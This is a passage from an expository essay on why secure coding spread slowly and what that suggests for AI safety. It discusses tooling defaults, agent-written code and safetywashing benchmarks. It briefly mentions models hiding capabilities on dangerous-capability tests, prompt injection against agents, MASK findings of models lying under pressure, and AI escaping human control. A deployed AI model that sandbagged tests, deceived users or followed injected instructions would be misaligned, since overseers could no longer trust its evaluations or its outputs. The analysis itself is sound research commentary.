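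Other organisations tried to reach the whole profession by publishing lists. OWASP published its first Top 10 of web application risks in 2003. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, opened a public catalogue of programming errors called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) in 2006. The CWE Top 25 first appeared in 2009.

| | Buffer overflow | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Check the length before copying | Parameterised query |
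| Remedy available | By 1988 at the latest | By 1997 for Java programmers |
| Detailed public explanation | 1996 | 1998 |
| Place in the 2025 CWE Top 25 | 5th, 11th, 14th and 16th, under different names | 2nd |
| Years from explanation to the 2025 list | 29 | 27 |

These gaps are minimums, because programmers still make both errors. Part of the reason is that people learning to program weren't taught the remedy for SQL injection. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (Crick, Davenport and colleagues, 2019) describes an analysis of the seven database textbooks in use at 44 leading US computer science departments. Five of these, used by 30 of the departments, didn't mention SQL injection. The more popular of the other two wrongly implied that escaping was equivalent to using parameters, so some students who learned about the danger still learned a weaker remedy.

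Online material had similar problems, which spread when programmers copied its code. Crick and colleagues cite researchers who found SQL injection errors in six of 30 web tutorials that ranked high in Google searches. The researchers then searched public projects for the tutorials' flawed code and confirmed 117 vulnerable copies, about 80% of them open to SQL injection. Another team examined 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure piece of that code, although some may have used it harmlessly.

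### What the rankings can and can't show

MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) lists 15 weaknesses that appeared in every Top 25 from 2019 to 2023, including SQL injection and writing outside a buffer. Eleven of the 15 were also on the 2024 and 2025 lists. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. In cross-site scripting, which is closely related to SQL injection, a website puts a visitor's text into a page without making it safe, and other visitors' browsers run it as a program.

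The 2025 list is still the latest known. MITRE had announced no 2026 list by 28 October, according to its *News & Events* (2026). One may be due soon, since the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) on 11 December 2025.

It is tempting to conclude that programmers are as careless as ever, but the rankings can't support that. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the 2025 ranking used 39,080 public records of flaws and gave each type of weakness a score:

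Score = relative frequency × relative severity × 100

Relative frequency compares the number of records for one weakness with the numbers for the rarest and the most common. The formula doesn't account for how many programs exist. Suppose 1,000 websites use databases and 200 of them have an SQL injection flaw. Twenty years later there are 100,000 such websites and 2,000 have the flaw. The share of sites with the flaw has fallen from 20% to 2%, but the number of them has grown tenfold. If other errors became rarer at the same pace, SQL injection would keep its rank. The list would also still have 25 entries even if programmers made far fewer errors.

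Comparing one year's list with another's is risky too, because MITRE keeps changing how it counts. The 2011 list relied on surveys and interviews, as SecurityWeek noted when MITRE switched to flaw records in 2019. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) reports another new method, after which only three weaknesses kept their rank. MITRE changed the method again in 2025, when it stopped converting every record to one of 130 broad types and began using the more precise labels that came with the records.

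This is why three kinds of buffer overflow appear on the 2025 list with no rank for the previous year, while a broad entry for memory errors dropped off. These errors were not new. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), one weakness in how programs manage access rights had 219 records under the new method but would have had 633 under the old one, probably enough to stay on the list. Cross-site scripting records rose by more than 3,000 in a year and SQL injection records by almost 1,000, but MITRE attributes part of the increase to overall growth in records and to missing labels the year before.

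Records of actual attacks are better evidence that the old errors still matter. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the catalogue's entries involve MITRE's stubborn weaknesses. But a weakness's rank on the 2025 list is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. SQL injection ranked second with only four flaws in the catalogue, while a related error that lets attackers run operating system commands ranked ninth with 20.

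The evidence supports the claim that these errors remain common enough for attackers to use, decades after the remedies became available. It doesn't show whether the average programmer makes them more or less often than in 1998.

### What computer science students had to learn

In *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce* (Cable, 2024), an adviser at CISA wrote that 23 of the 24 leading US computer science programmes didn't require a security course. The number hadn't changed since Cable, then a student, reported it more than four years earlier. The exception was the University of California, San Diego, according to cablej's table, *Security requirements for computer science degrees*. Several of the table's links lead to course requirements from 2016 to 2019, so some entries may be out of date.

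*The Shocking Data Security Gap in Computer Science Education* (Bertram, 2016) had earlier reported similar figures, with none of the top 10 US programmes and only three of the top 50 requiring a security course. The figures for the top 10 came from CloudPassage, which sold security products and so had an interest in finding a gap.

Newer figures for a broader group of universities are better. ABET, which accredits American computing degrees, has required them to cover security since 2019. *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Computer Science Programs* (Schilling, 2025) reviews the catalogues of 81 accredited programmes. Of these, 43% required a course focused on security and 19% covered it in other required courses. The remaining 38% didn't document how they taught it, though some lecturers probably taught more than the catalogue listed. Accreditation is optional,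 so these figures don't show that the 24 leading programmes have changed.

Britain started earlier. Its professional body for computing, BCS, has required accredited degrees to cover information security since 2010, and Crick and colleagues report that at least 61% of UK courses had compulsory security content by 2019. They think accreditation plausibly explains why Britain was ahead of the United States, where professional bodies had recommended much the same curriculum but hadn't made it a condition of accreditation. If they are right, requiring security content achieved in a few years what recommending it had not, at least on paper.

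Drawing on a workshop with teachers, Cable gives three reasons why universities were slow to teach security. Teachers saw it as a specialism, few had studied it themselves, and employers rarely asked for it when hiring programmers. *Cybersecurity as a Crosscutting Concept Across an Undergrad Computer Science Curriculum* (2023) describes another obstacle. When security was added to ordinary courses, students were enthusiastic and still remembered it several years later, but the teachers and the visiting expert had too little incentive to keep it going.

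Many programmers therefore start work without the basics. Gerosa, Wheeler and Hendrick (2024) questioned 398 software professionals for the *Secure Software Development Education 2024 Survey*. They classed 28% as unfamiliar with secure development, including 75% of those with less than a year's experience. Of all respondents, 53% had never taken a course on it. The 28% includes people who called themselves "somewhat familiar", which makes the problem look worse, but people who answer a survey about security education probably know more than average. Among data scientists, the group closest to machine learning practitioners, 73% named lack of awareness and training as a major obstacle.

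### Why adoption was so slow, and whether AI safety is different

By most of Rogers's criteria, the parameterised query should have spread quickly. It is simple, programmers can try it on one command at a time, and it doesn't make the program perform worse, whereas adversarial training often weakens a model's performance. But its benefit, like that of adversarial training, isn't visible until someone attacks.

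Programmers consequently tend to leave out protection unless somebody asks for it. Crick and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 student developers built password storage for an imaginary social network. Researchers told ten of them that it had to be secure, and none of the other ten added any security. Developers may even remove protection they already have. By default, Spring, a popular Java toolkit, blocks an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another. Developers could see the errors this protection caused but not the attacks it prevented, and when they asked about the errors on Stack Overflow, the accepted answers all recommended switching it off. One grateful user had "no idea why it was enabled by default".

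AI safety has the same problem, and it is probably worse. A model that has skipped a dangerous-capability test looks the same to customers as one that has passed it. Criminals constantly probe ordinary software, so its flaws eventually come to light, but rare failures of very capable models might give no such warning. Users do quickly notice everyday failures, such as a chatbot being abusive or making things up, and companies have a commercial reason to fix them.

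Insecure software also largely harms people who didn't write it. If a shop loses its customers' data, the customers may be defrauded, while the company that wrote the shop's software may lose nothing. The same is true of many harms from AI, such as scams and cyberattacks, but less true of the worst ones, since an AI system that escaped human control would endanger its developers too. That gives AI developers a personal reason for caution that software companies never had, but only if they believe the danger is real. Even then, a company that races ahead gets the profit and bears only a small part of the risk.

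In the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, lack of time was the most common obstacle to secure development, at 58%, ahead of lack of awareness and training at 50%. These results suggest that old flaws persist because of both incentives and gaps in knowledge, although Sachin Kode, head of security at a company that sells security software, told SecurityBrief US that the problem was "not a knowledge gap" but a matter of incentives. Deadlines matter in AI too, where companies are under at least as much pressure to release products quickly.

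Of the reasons secure coding spread slowly, old code applies least to machine learning. Companies still depend on programs written in C decades ago, and Help Net Security notes that rewriting them in a safer language can take years and cost a great deal. Teaching programmers better habits doesn't fix that code. Frontier labs, by contrast, replace their main models often, so a better training method could reach most of their users within a year or so. Models that anyone can download are the exception, because copies stay in use after the developer has released something safer.

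Legal liability for software has been weak, and licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage. CISA has relied on voluntary pledges for years, and Help Net Security says they have underdelivered. It also says vendors are reluctant to accept CISA's phrase "owning security outcomes", which hints at legal liability. The law on harm from AI is less settled, so AI companies could face stronger incentives than software companies did, or the same weak ones.

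A programmer who uses a parameterised query correctly prevents SQL injection in that command, and a colleague can confirm this by reading the code. AI safety is also harder because researchers have no comparable remedy for a model that pursues the wrong goal or hides what it can do. They can spread the habit of testing for such problems, but a test can miss them, and an engineer who finds one may not know how to fix it.

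## What reduced software vulnerabilities, teaching or safer tools?

Java programmers have been able to guard against SQL injection with parameterised queries since 1997, but nothing made them do so. Google eventually made this the only method its programmers could easily use, and SQL injection almost disappeared from its internal code. Safer tools seem to have succeeded there where decades of advice elsewhere did not, although somebody had to understand the problem well enough to build them.

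### Why experts still make mistakes

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) draws on a decade of work by Google's security engineers. Kern argues that educating developers can't reduce flaws far enough, because a large program may contain thousands of places where one slip creates a vulnerability, and even developers who fully understand the danger will sometimes slip.

Suppose a programmer handles untrusted text correctly 99.9% of the time and writes a program that must handle it in 1,000 places. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A course that halved the programmer's error rate would raise this to about 61%, but roughly two in five such programs would still have at least one flaw, which may be enough for an attacker.

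Some mistakes also depend on code the programmer has never read. In one of Kern's examples, a developer notices that a program never releases some memory and adds a line to release it. But other code in the program still uses that memory, so the fix creates a new vulnerability. The standard advice not to use memory after releasing it is correct, but it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know the other code exists. Reviews and automated tests catch only a fraction of such errors.

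Kern therefore wants companies to treat common flaws as faults in the languages and libraries programmers use. A single lesson could still help a great deal for someone who has never heard of SQL injection and may write code vulnerable to it nearly every time. But Kern's argument suggests that programmers would still write a lot of vulnerable software even if all of them were fully trained.

### A database that rejects ordinary text

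Most programs store text the same way whether the programmer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a website. Google's internal interface to its Spanner database instead accepts only a special kind of text, called a TrustedSqlString:

1. The programmer writes the fixed part of the command in the program, with a blank for the customer's surname.
2. A set of approved functions turns this into a TrustedSqlString. They accept text that is part of the program itself or comes from a trusted source, such as a configuration file. They have no option for adding any other text.
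3. The program supplies the surname separately, as in any parameterised query.
4. If the programmer instead joins the surname to the command, the result is ordinary text. The compiler, which turns the programmer's code into something a computer can run, reports an error and stops.

A programmer who has never heard of SQL injection is therefore protected from it. The protection is stricter than most safe defaults because no simple setting turns it off. A determined programmer could still get around it, but Google relies on a second person reviewing each change to catch this.

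Google used the same approach against cross-site scripting. Kern reports that the company once tended to find tens of these flaws a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. Ten years later, in 2024, the yearly number across all applications built with the new tools was in the low single digits, and some of those flaws came from old components Google had exempted. Nobody had ever reported one in the Google Photos website. SQL injection was "essentially a nonissue". A small team maintained the tools for many thousands of web developers.

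Kern doesn't give yearly counts or compare Google with a similar company that relied on training. Google also has more money for security than almost anyone. Even so, general carefulness doesn't easily explain a fall from tens of flaws per application to a handful across all applications, especially when the same two errors were still common elsewhere.

### Android's move to Rust

Android, Google's operating system for phones, had a similar problem with buffer overflows and other memory errors. Around 2019 its developers began writing more of their new code in languages that prevent these errors, including Rust, and left most of the old code alone. In September 2024, Google reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20%.

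Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so this fall may seem surprisingly fast. The explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, since people gradually find and fix the older ones. Google describes this with exponential decay:

density after t years = density in new code × e^(−t/λ)

If λ, the average lifetime of a vulnerability, is 2.5 years, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14%, as many vulnerabilities per line as new code. A study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which would make the figure about 29%. Either way, a company can get much of the benefit of safer tools without rewriting its old programs, which is slow and expensive.

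The share of flaws that are memory errors can't show on its own whether phones have become safer, because it can fall when the number of memory errors doesn't. In 2023 the share in Android fell while the number rose slightly. Google says the number has dropped over the longer period, and it projected 36 for the whole of 2024. But the share would also fall if people found more flaws of other kinds. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Android now fixes hundreds of flaws in a month. If a fifth of 200 flaws were memory errors, that would be 40 in one month, more than Google projected for all of 2024, though the two counts may cover different components.

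Rust also seems to have saved time. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. The comparison used changes of similar size by overlapping groups of Google developers, but the work wasn't randomly assigned, so developers may have used Rust for cleaner, newer parts of Android and C++ for awkward repairs to old ones.

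Google was also measuring its own code, and it has publicly backed Rust and given the Rust Foundation a $1 million grant. Its largest reported improvement is a more than thousandfold reduction in memory vulnerabilities per line. That figure comes from comparing one near-miss in about 5 million lines of Rust with a historical rate of about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++. An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and attackers have had much longer to search the older code. Still, a reduction a hundred times smaller would be more than tenfold, which would be impressive.

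If the time savings are real, they help explain why developers accepted the change. Unlike adversarial training, Rust gives engineers a benefit they can see within a week, which would make them more likely to adopt it under Rogers's theory.

### Will programmers protect passwords without being told?

A website should store each user's password as a hash, which is the result of a calculation that is hard to reverse. If it stored the passwords themselves, a thief who copied the database could use them all. The website should also add random text, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

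*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which ten students received no security instruction and none protected the passwords. Five of those ten used Spring, which has a built-in function for storing passwords safely. Of the ten students who received the instruction, four scored at least 6 out of 7, the researchers' threshold for a secure solution, and three of those four used Spring's function. The function helped students who were already trying to be secure but not the others, because students had to choose to use it. The researchers found no framework that stored passwords securely by default.

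Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. In a pilot study, some students who hadn't been asked for security finished the task, read a survey question about security, and then went back to add it. Others in these studies said they would have stored passwords securely for a real company. But *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) reports that freelancers hired for a later study also left passwords unprotected unless someone prompted them.

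In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 80 freelancers, randomly assigned to four groups of 20. If a freelancer left the passwords readable, the researchers returned the work and asked for secure storage.

| Instruction | Mean first score (out of 7) | Submissions returned | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 | 5.2 |
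| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 | 3.9 |

Asking for security made a large difference. Telling people to use AI may have made their first attempts worse, but the difference in scores (1.3 versus 0.3) wasn't statistically significant. In the group that received both instructions, people who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because the non-users may have been the people who paid least attention to instructions in general.

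The final scores are more useful for comparing teaching with tools. The researchers returned work that left passwords unprotected, which a strict tool could do automatically, and 35 of the 41 people affected sent in a new version. Several of the other six believed the passwords were already safe because they had used Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can reverse. A tool that refused to store such passwords wouldn't depend on what programmers believed about Base64.

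Yardim and colleagues collected these data between February and June 2024, when most participants who used AI asked a chatbot for help. Programmers now often give the whole job to an AI agent.

### Is code by AI agents any safer?

Tests from 2026 produced very different results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, without mentioning security. Five produced working code about 90% of the time, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure on only 25.1% of tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 did both on 86.7% of 48 tasks.

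Neither figure is a good estimate for everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult vulnerabilities, so their tasks contained more opportunities for security mistakes than ordinary work does. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined changes that people and agents had proposed to real public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Among the changes the study's software could analyse, 2.9% of those by agents contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of those by people. The software couldn't confirm that these were real vulnerabilities and would have missed subtler ones, but the results suggest that agents were no worse than people at avoiding obvious mistakes.

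Like the students, agents also tend to leave out protection nobody requested. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, and a fourth gained only one. Even then, most of the code was either insecure or didn't work. In the 48-task study, a similar request made more of the code secure but less of it work, so the share that was both secure and working rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

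The tools an agent works with can determine whether its code is secure. In one task, Kimi K3 had to write code to read files that users uploaded. It used a popular library's standard loading function, which attackers can exploit because it lets a file's contents determine what kinds of object the program creates. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safer option, and their code passed both sets. If that option had been the default, Kimi K3's code would probably have passed too.

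Existing code can influence agents in a similar way. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill gaps in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code nearby was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability 91% of the time when the nearby code was secure and 42% when it wasn't. The average difference across five agents was 35.4 percentage points. The experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the effect was large for every agent. Warning agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

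When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the flaw about 70% of the time. Like the students who returned to their work after reading the survey, the agents often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that added a comment calling its code highly insecure but left the code unchanged.

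People could check everything an agent produces, but that paper points out that they use AI largely to save time. Using a tool like TrustedSqlString takes no extra time, and the tool rejects an unsafe query whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### Who builds the tools, and who asks for them?

Supporters of norms and training can reply that these tools depended on people's expertise and cooperation. The people who designed TrustedSqlString had spent years studying injection attacks. Managers had to pay for the work, and thousands of developers had to put up with a compiler that rejected code they were used to writing. Developers who don't see the point of a protection may switch it off, as some Spring users did.

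Developers needed training to use Rust too. Review times for Rust code improved noticeably between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep thinks may be because Android's developers had become better at the language. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers take over some of the responsibility for avoiding memory errors. In 2025, a buffer overflow in such code nearly reached the public. Another built-in protection would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, and the team responded partly by preparing a new course on unsafe code.

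This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower kind of teaching than a campaign to change a whole profession. Google needed a few experts to design the tools and some managers willing to impose them. Most of its web developers didn't need to become experts in injection attacks.

Outside a company like Google, though, nobody can impose a tool on everyone. Thousands of small firms choose their own languages and libraries, and they will choose safe ones only if their programmers or customers care. A norm of choosing safe tools could be very useful here, because programmers would need to be careful only once per project, rather than in the thousand places where careful coding requires it. A programmer who gets 99.9% of decisions right will almost certainly choose the right tool.

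### Making secure products a legal duty

Governments can also create demand for safer tools. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to phone apps. Its first major duties for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Manufacturers must now tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products or that a severe incident has affected its security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a remedy for an exploited flaw is available, or within a month for a severe incident.

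These reports won't prevent the original mistakes, but the rest of the Act might. According to *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), the Act applies in full from December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The most serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of such a fine may persuade managers to adopt safer tools even if they ignored colleagues' advice to do so.

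It is too early to know whether this will work. New York's hiring law also imposed a duty and a fine, but weak enforcement left it with little effect. The Act has an advantage because attackers and independent researchers often expose insecure products, so regulators don't have to rely entirely on company reports. However, the Act is a cybersecurity law. It could require a company to fix an AI app that lets thieves steal users' data, but it wasn't designed to deal with a model that pursues the wrong goal.

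### Which AI safety practices could become defaults?

TrustedSqlString works because its designers could state an exact rule that a computer can check, namely that the command must come from the programmer or another trusted source. Every query also has to pass through the same interface, and following the rule takes the programmer very little effort. Some AI safety practices come close to meeting these conditions.

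| Practice | What a tool could do | What would remain unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on unseen data | Set data aside and search the training data for copies of test questions | Reworded questions, and researchers who keep trying until they get a good score |
| Opening downloaded models | Refuse files that try to run hidden programs | A model that its maker trained to misbehave |
| Restricting AI agents | Give an agent only the files and accounts it needs, and ask a person before it spends money | Harm the agent can do within its permissions, and people who approve every request |
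| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Run a standard test and block release without a result | Weak tests, and models that hide what they can do |
| Resisting prompt injection | Block risky actions after an agent reads text from a stranger | Malicious text that changes the agent's answers |
| Giving a model the right goals | Nothing reliable yet | Most of the problem |

The practices near the top of the table are the easiest to build into tools. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, changed its default settings in 2025 so that opening a model file no longer lets the file run arbitrary code. People who update the library get this protection without taking a course or reading a paper. Restrictions on agents are also promising, because they can limit damage even when nobody knows why an agent misbehaved. They follow Saltzer and Schroeder's old principle of giving each program only the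 access it needs.

The comparison with ordinary software fails for prompt injection, which resembles SQL injection but has no equivalent of the parameterised query. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and has to distinguish the parts it should obey from those it shouldn't. Developers can train it to ignore instructions in emails, but can't guarantee that it will.

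Wu and colleagues found a similar limit in ordinary code. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors produced working, secure code, compared with 0.7% of attempts at tasks involving the exposure of private information. An agent can often infer from nearby code that it should check a length, but it can't infer which information a company wants to keep private unless someone has written that down. People must also make many AI safety decisions before a tool can enforce them, including how much risk is acceptable and who should be allowed to use a dangerous ability.

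Software can't yet check whether a model has the wrong goals, because nobody can define a safe goal precisely enough. Until somebody can, practitioners need to look for warning signs and be willing to delay a release when they find them, which depends much more on norms than preventing SQL injection does. A compulsory test could weaken those norms if engineers treated a pass as proof that the model was safe and stopped looking for problems themselves.

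## Does work labelled as safety make systems safer?

Passing a test is poor evidence of safety if the test measures something else. People who want safety norms to spread therefore face two further objections: dilution, in which a concept loses meaning as it spreads, and safetywashing, which is presenting work as progress on safety when it does little for safety in particular.

Dilution and safetywashing can each happen without the other. A lecturer who teaches alignment as making a chatbot polite dilutes the term, because students learn less than it used to mean, but the lecturer hasn't exaggerated anything. A company may be safetywashing when it advertises its larger model as better aligned, even if it and its customers agree on exactly what alignment means.

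The word "safetywashing" caught on among AI safety researchers after Adam Scholl proposed it in a short essay, *Safetywashing* (2022). Scholl modelled it on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. One example was a new company that planned to train AI to operate every piece of software with a public interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A reader replied that people in AI ethics had already been using the term in 2018. In *Beware safety-washing* (2023), Vaintrob applied the term to AI companies more generally. Vaintrob's list of tactics includes confusing safety with other qualities customers want, and concentrating on whichever kind of safety is convenient.

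A reader of *Beware safety-washing* pointed out in a comment that anyone can look up an oil company's carbon emissions, but people don't agree on what a safe AI company would do, so it is hard to show that a particular company is acting unsafely.

### How to test a safety benchmark

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a measurement that could help. If a safety benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as tests of general ability, a company can raise its "safety" score just by training a more capable model. They checked for this in four steps:

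1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that best separates the models. Models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at medicine, so one number can summarise much of both. This number was the model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation between models.
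4. They compared the order of the models on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation.

The formula for the correlation, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five models and two safety tests:

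| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | d² for X | Rank on test Y | d² for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 26 |

For test X, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9, so the models' capability ranking almost perfectly predicts their order on X. For test Y, it is 1 − (6 × 26) ÷ (5 × 24) = −0.3, so the more capable models did slightly worse, though with only five models this could easily be chance.

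### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 would be 90%. They call any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For every test in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

| Area | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% |
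| | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 62.1% |
| Ethics | Knowing everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| Bias | Three common tests | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (avoiding popular misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | Two sets of difficult questions | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Robustness of language models | Older tests with altered or tricky text | 45.8% to 81.5% |
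| | Jailbreaks | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Weapons | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% to −81.1% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely measured general capability. It was hard to tell which ones from their descriptions. For example, knowing moral rules and behaving morally both sound like ethics, but more capable models scored better on knowing the rules and worse on behaving morally.

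The term "scalable oversight" has also been diluted. It originally meant finding ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use it for work that makes models better at mathematics, and that the datasets usually used to study it are just hard exams.

The formula used to measure a safety property can matter as much as the property chosen. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with language models' accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers. When Ren and colleagues used a calibration measure that doesn't reward correct answers, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

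### Newer models and newer tests

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the models in the study were far weaker than today's. In *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers tried to build a test that separates honesty from knowledge. They put a model in a situation where lying would be useful, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. They then asked it neutrally about the same fact, several times, to find out what it believed. If its statement under pressure contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%).

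The negative figure may exaggerate how dishonest the larger models were. The honesty score counts a model as not lying if it has no consistent belief about the question, so a model that knows little has fewer chances to lie.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same kind of safety often differed on which models were best. For refusal and bias, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A shared scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

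They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, behaved more like a reasoning score than like other bias scores. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

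Desai and colleagues think safety may have many parts that vary independently, so they don't conclude that tests that disagree are all bad. *Safetywashing*'s data fit this view. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the benchmarks that had seemed independent of capability and found that most of them, apart from the three jailbreak tests, had little correlation with one another. If safety does have many separate parts, a single score would hide most of what a buyer needs to know.

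*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports how 18 models scored on tests of AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. But it scored worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of what agents did, because it labelled almost everything unsafe. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent.

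R-Judge's main score has a flaw that doesn't depend on any particular model. The score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored, although the program can't distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour.

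### Does a high correlation make a safety test useless?

A test can correlate with capability and still measure something that prevents harm. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to check drug doses. More capable models will probably make fewer mistakes, so scores on a test of dosing errors would correlate strongly with capability. But a patient could die if the hospital ignored those scores.

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that won't shrink as companies train better models. This is a reasonable rule, but a rank correlation is weak evidence that a problem will shrink enough. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, gave dangerous advice in 50%, 49%, 48%, 47% and 46% of cases, the rank correlation between capability and safety would be a perfect 1, but the most capable model would still give dangerous advice almost half the time.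 Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by also looking at how steeply scores rise with capability.

Comparing different models also doesn't show what a particular safety technique does. TruthfulQA scores mostly rise with capability across models, but a technique might still raise one model's score without making it any better at mathematics, which would be real progress on truthfulness.

A low correlation with capability proves even less, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned safety scores at random would have a correlation near zero and would be worthless. A strong negative correlation can also be misleading. Small models score well on the weapons test because they know little about any subject, so a good score doesn't show that their makers took precautions.

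Correlations from a few models are unreliable too. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### What counts as AI safety?

Whether somebody is safetywashing also depends on what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This broad definition includes research on biased hiring software and invasions of privacy, as well as on AI that might escape human control.

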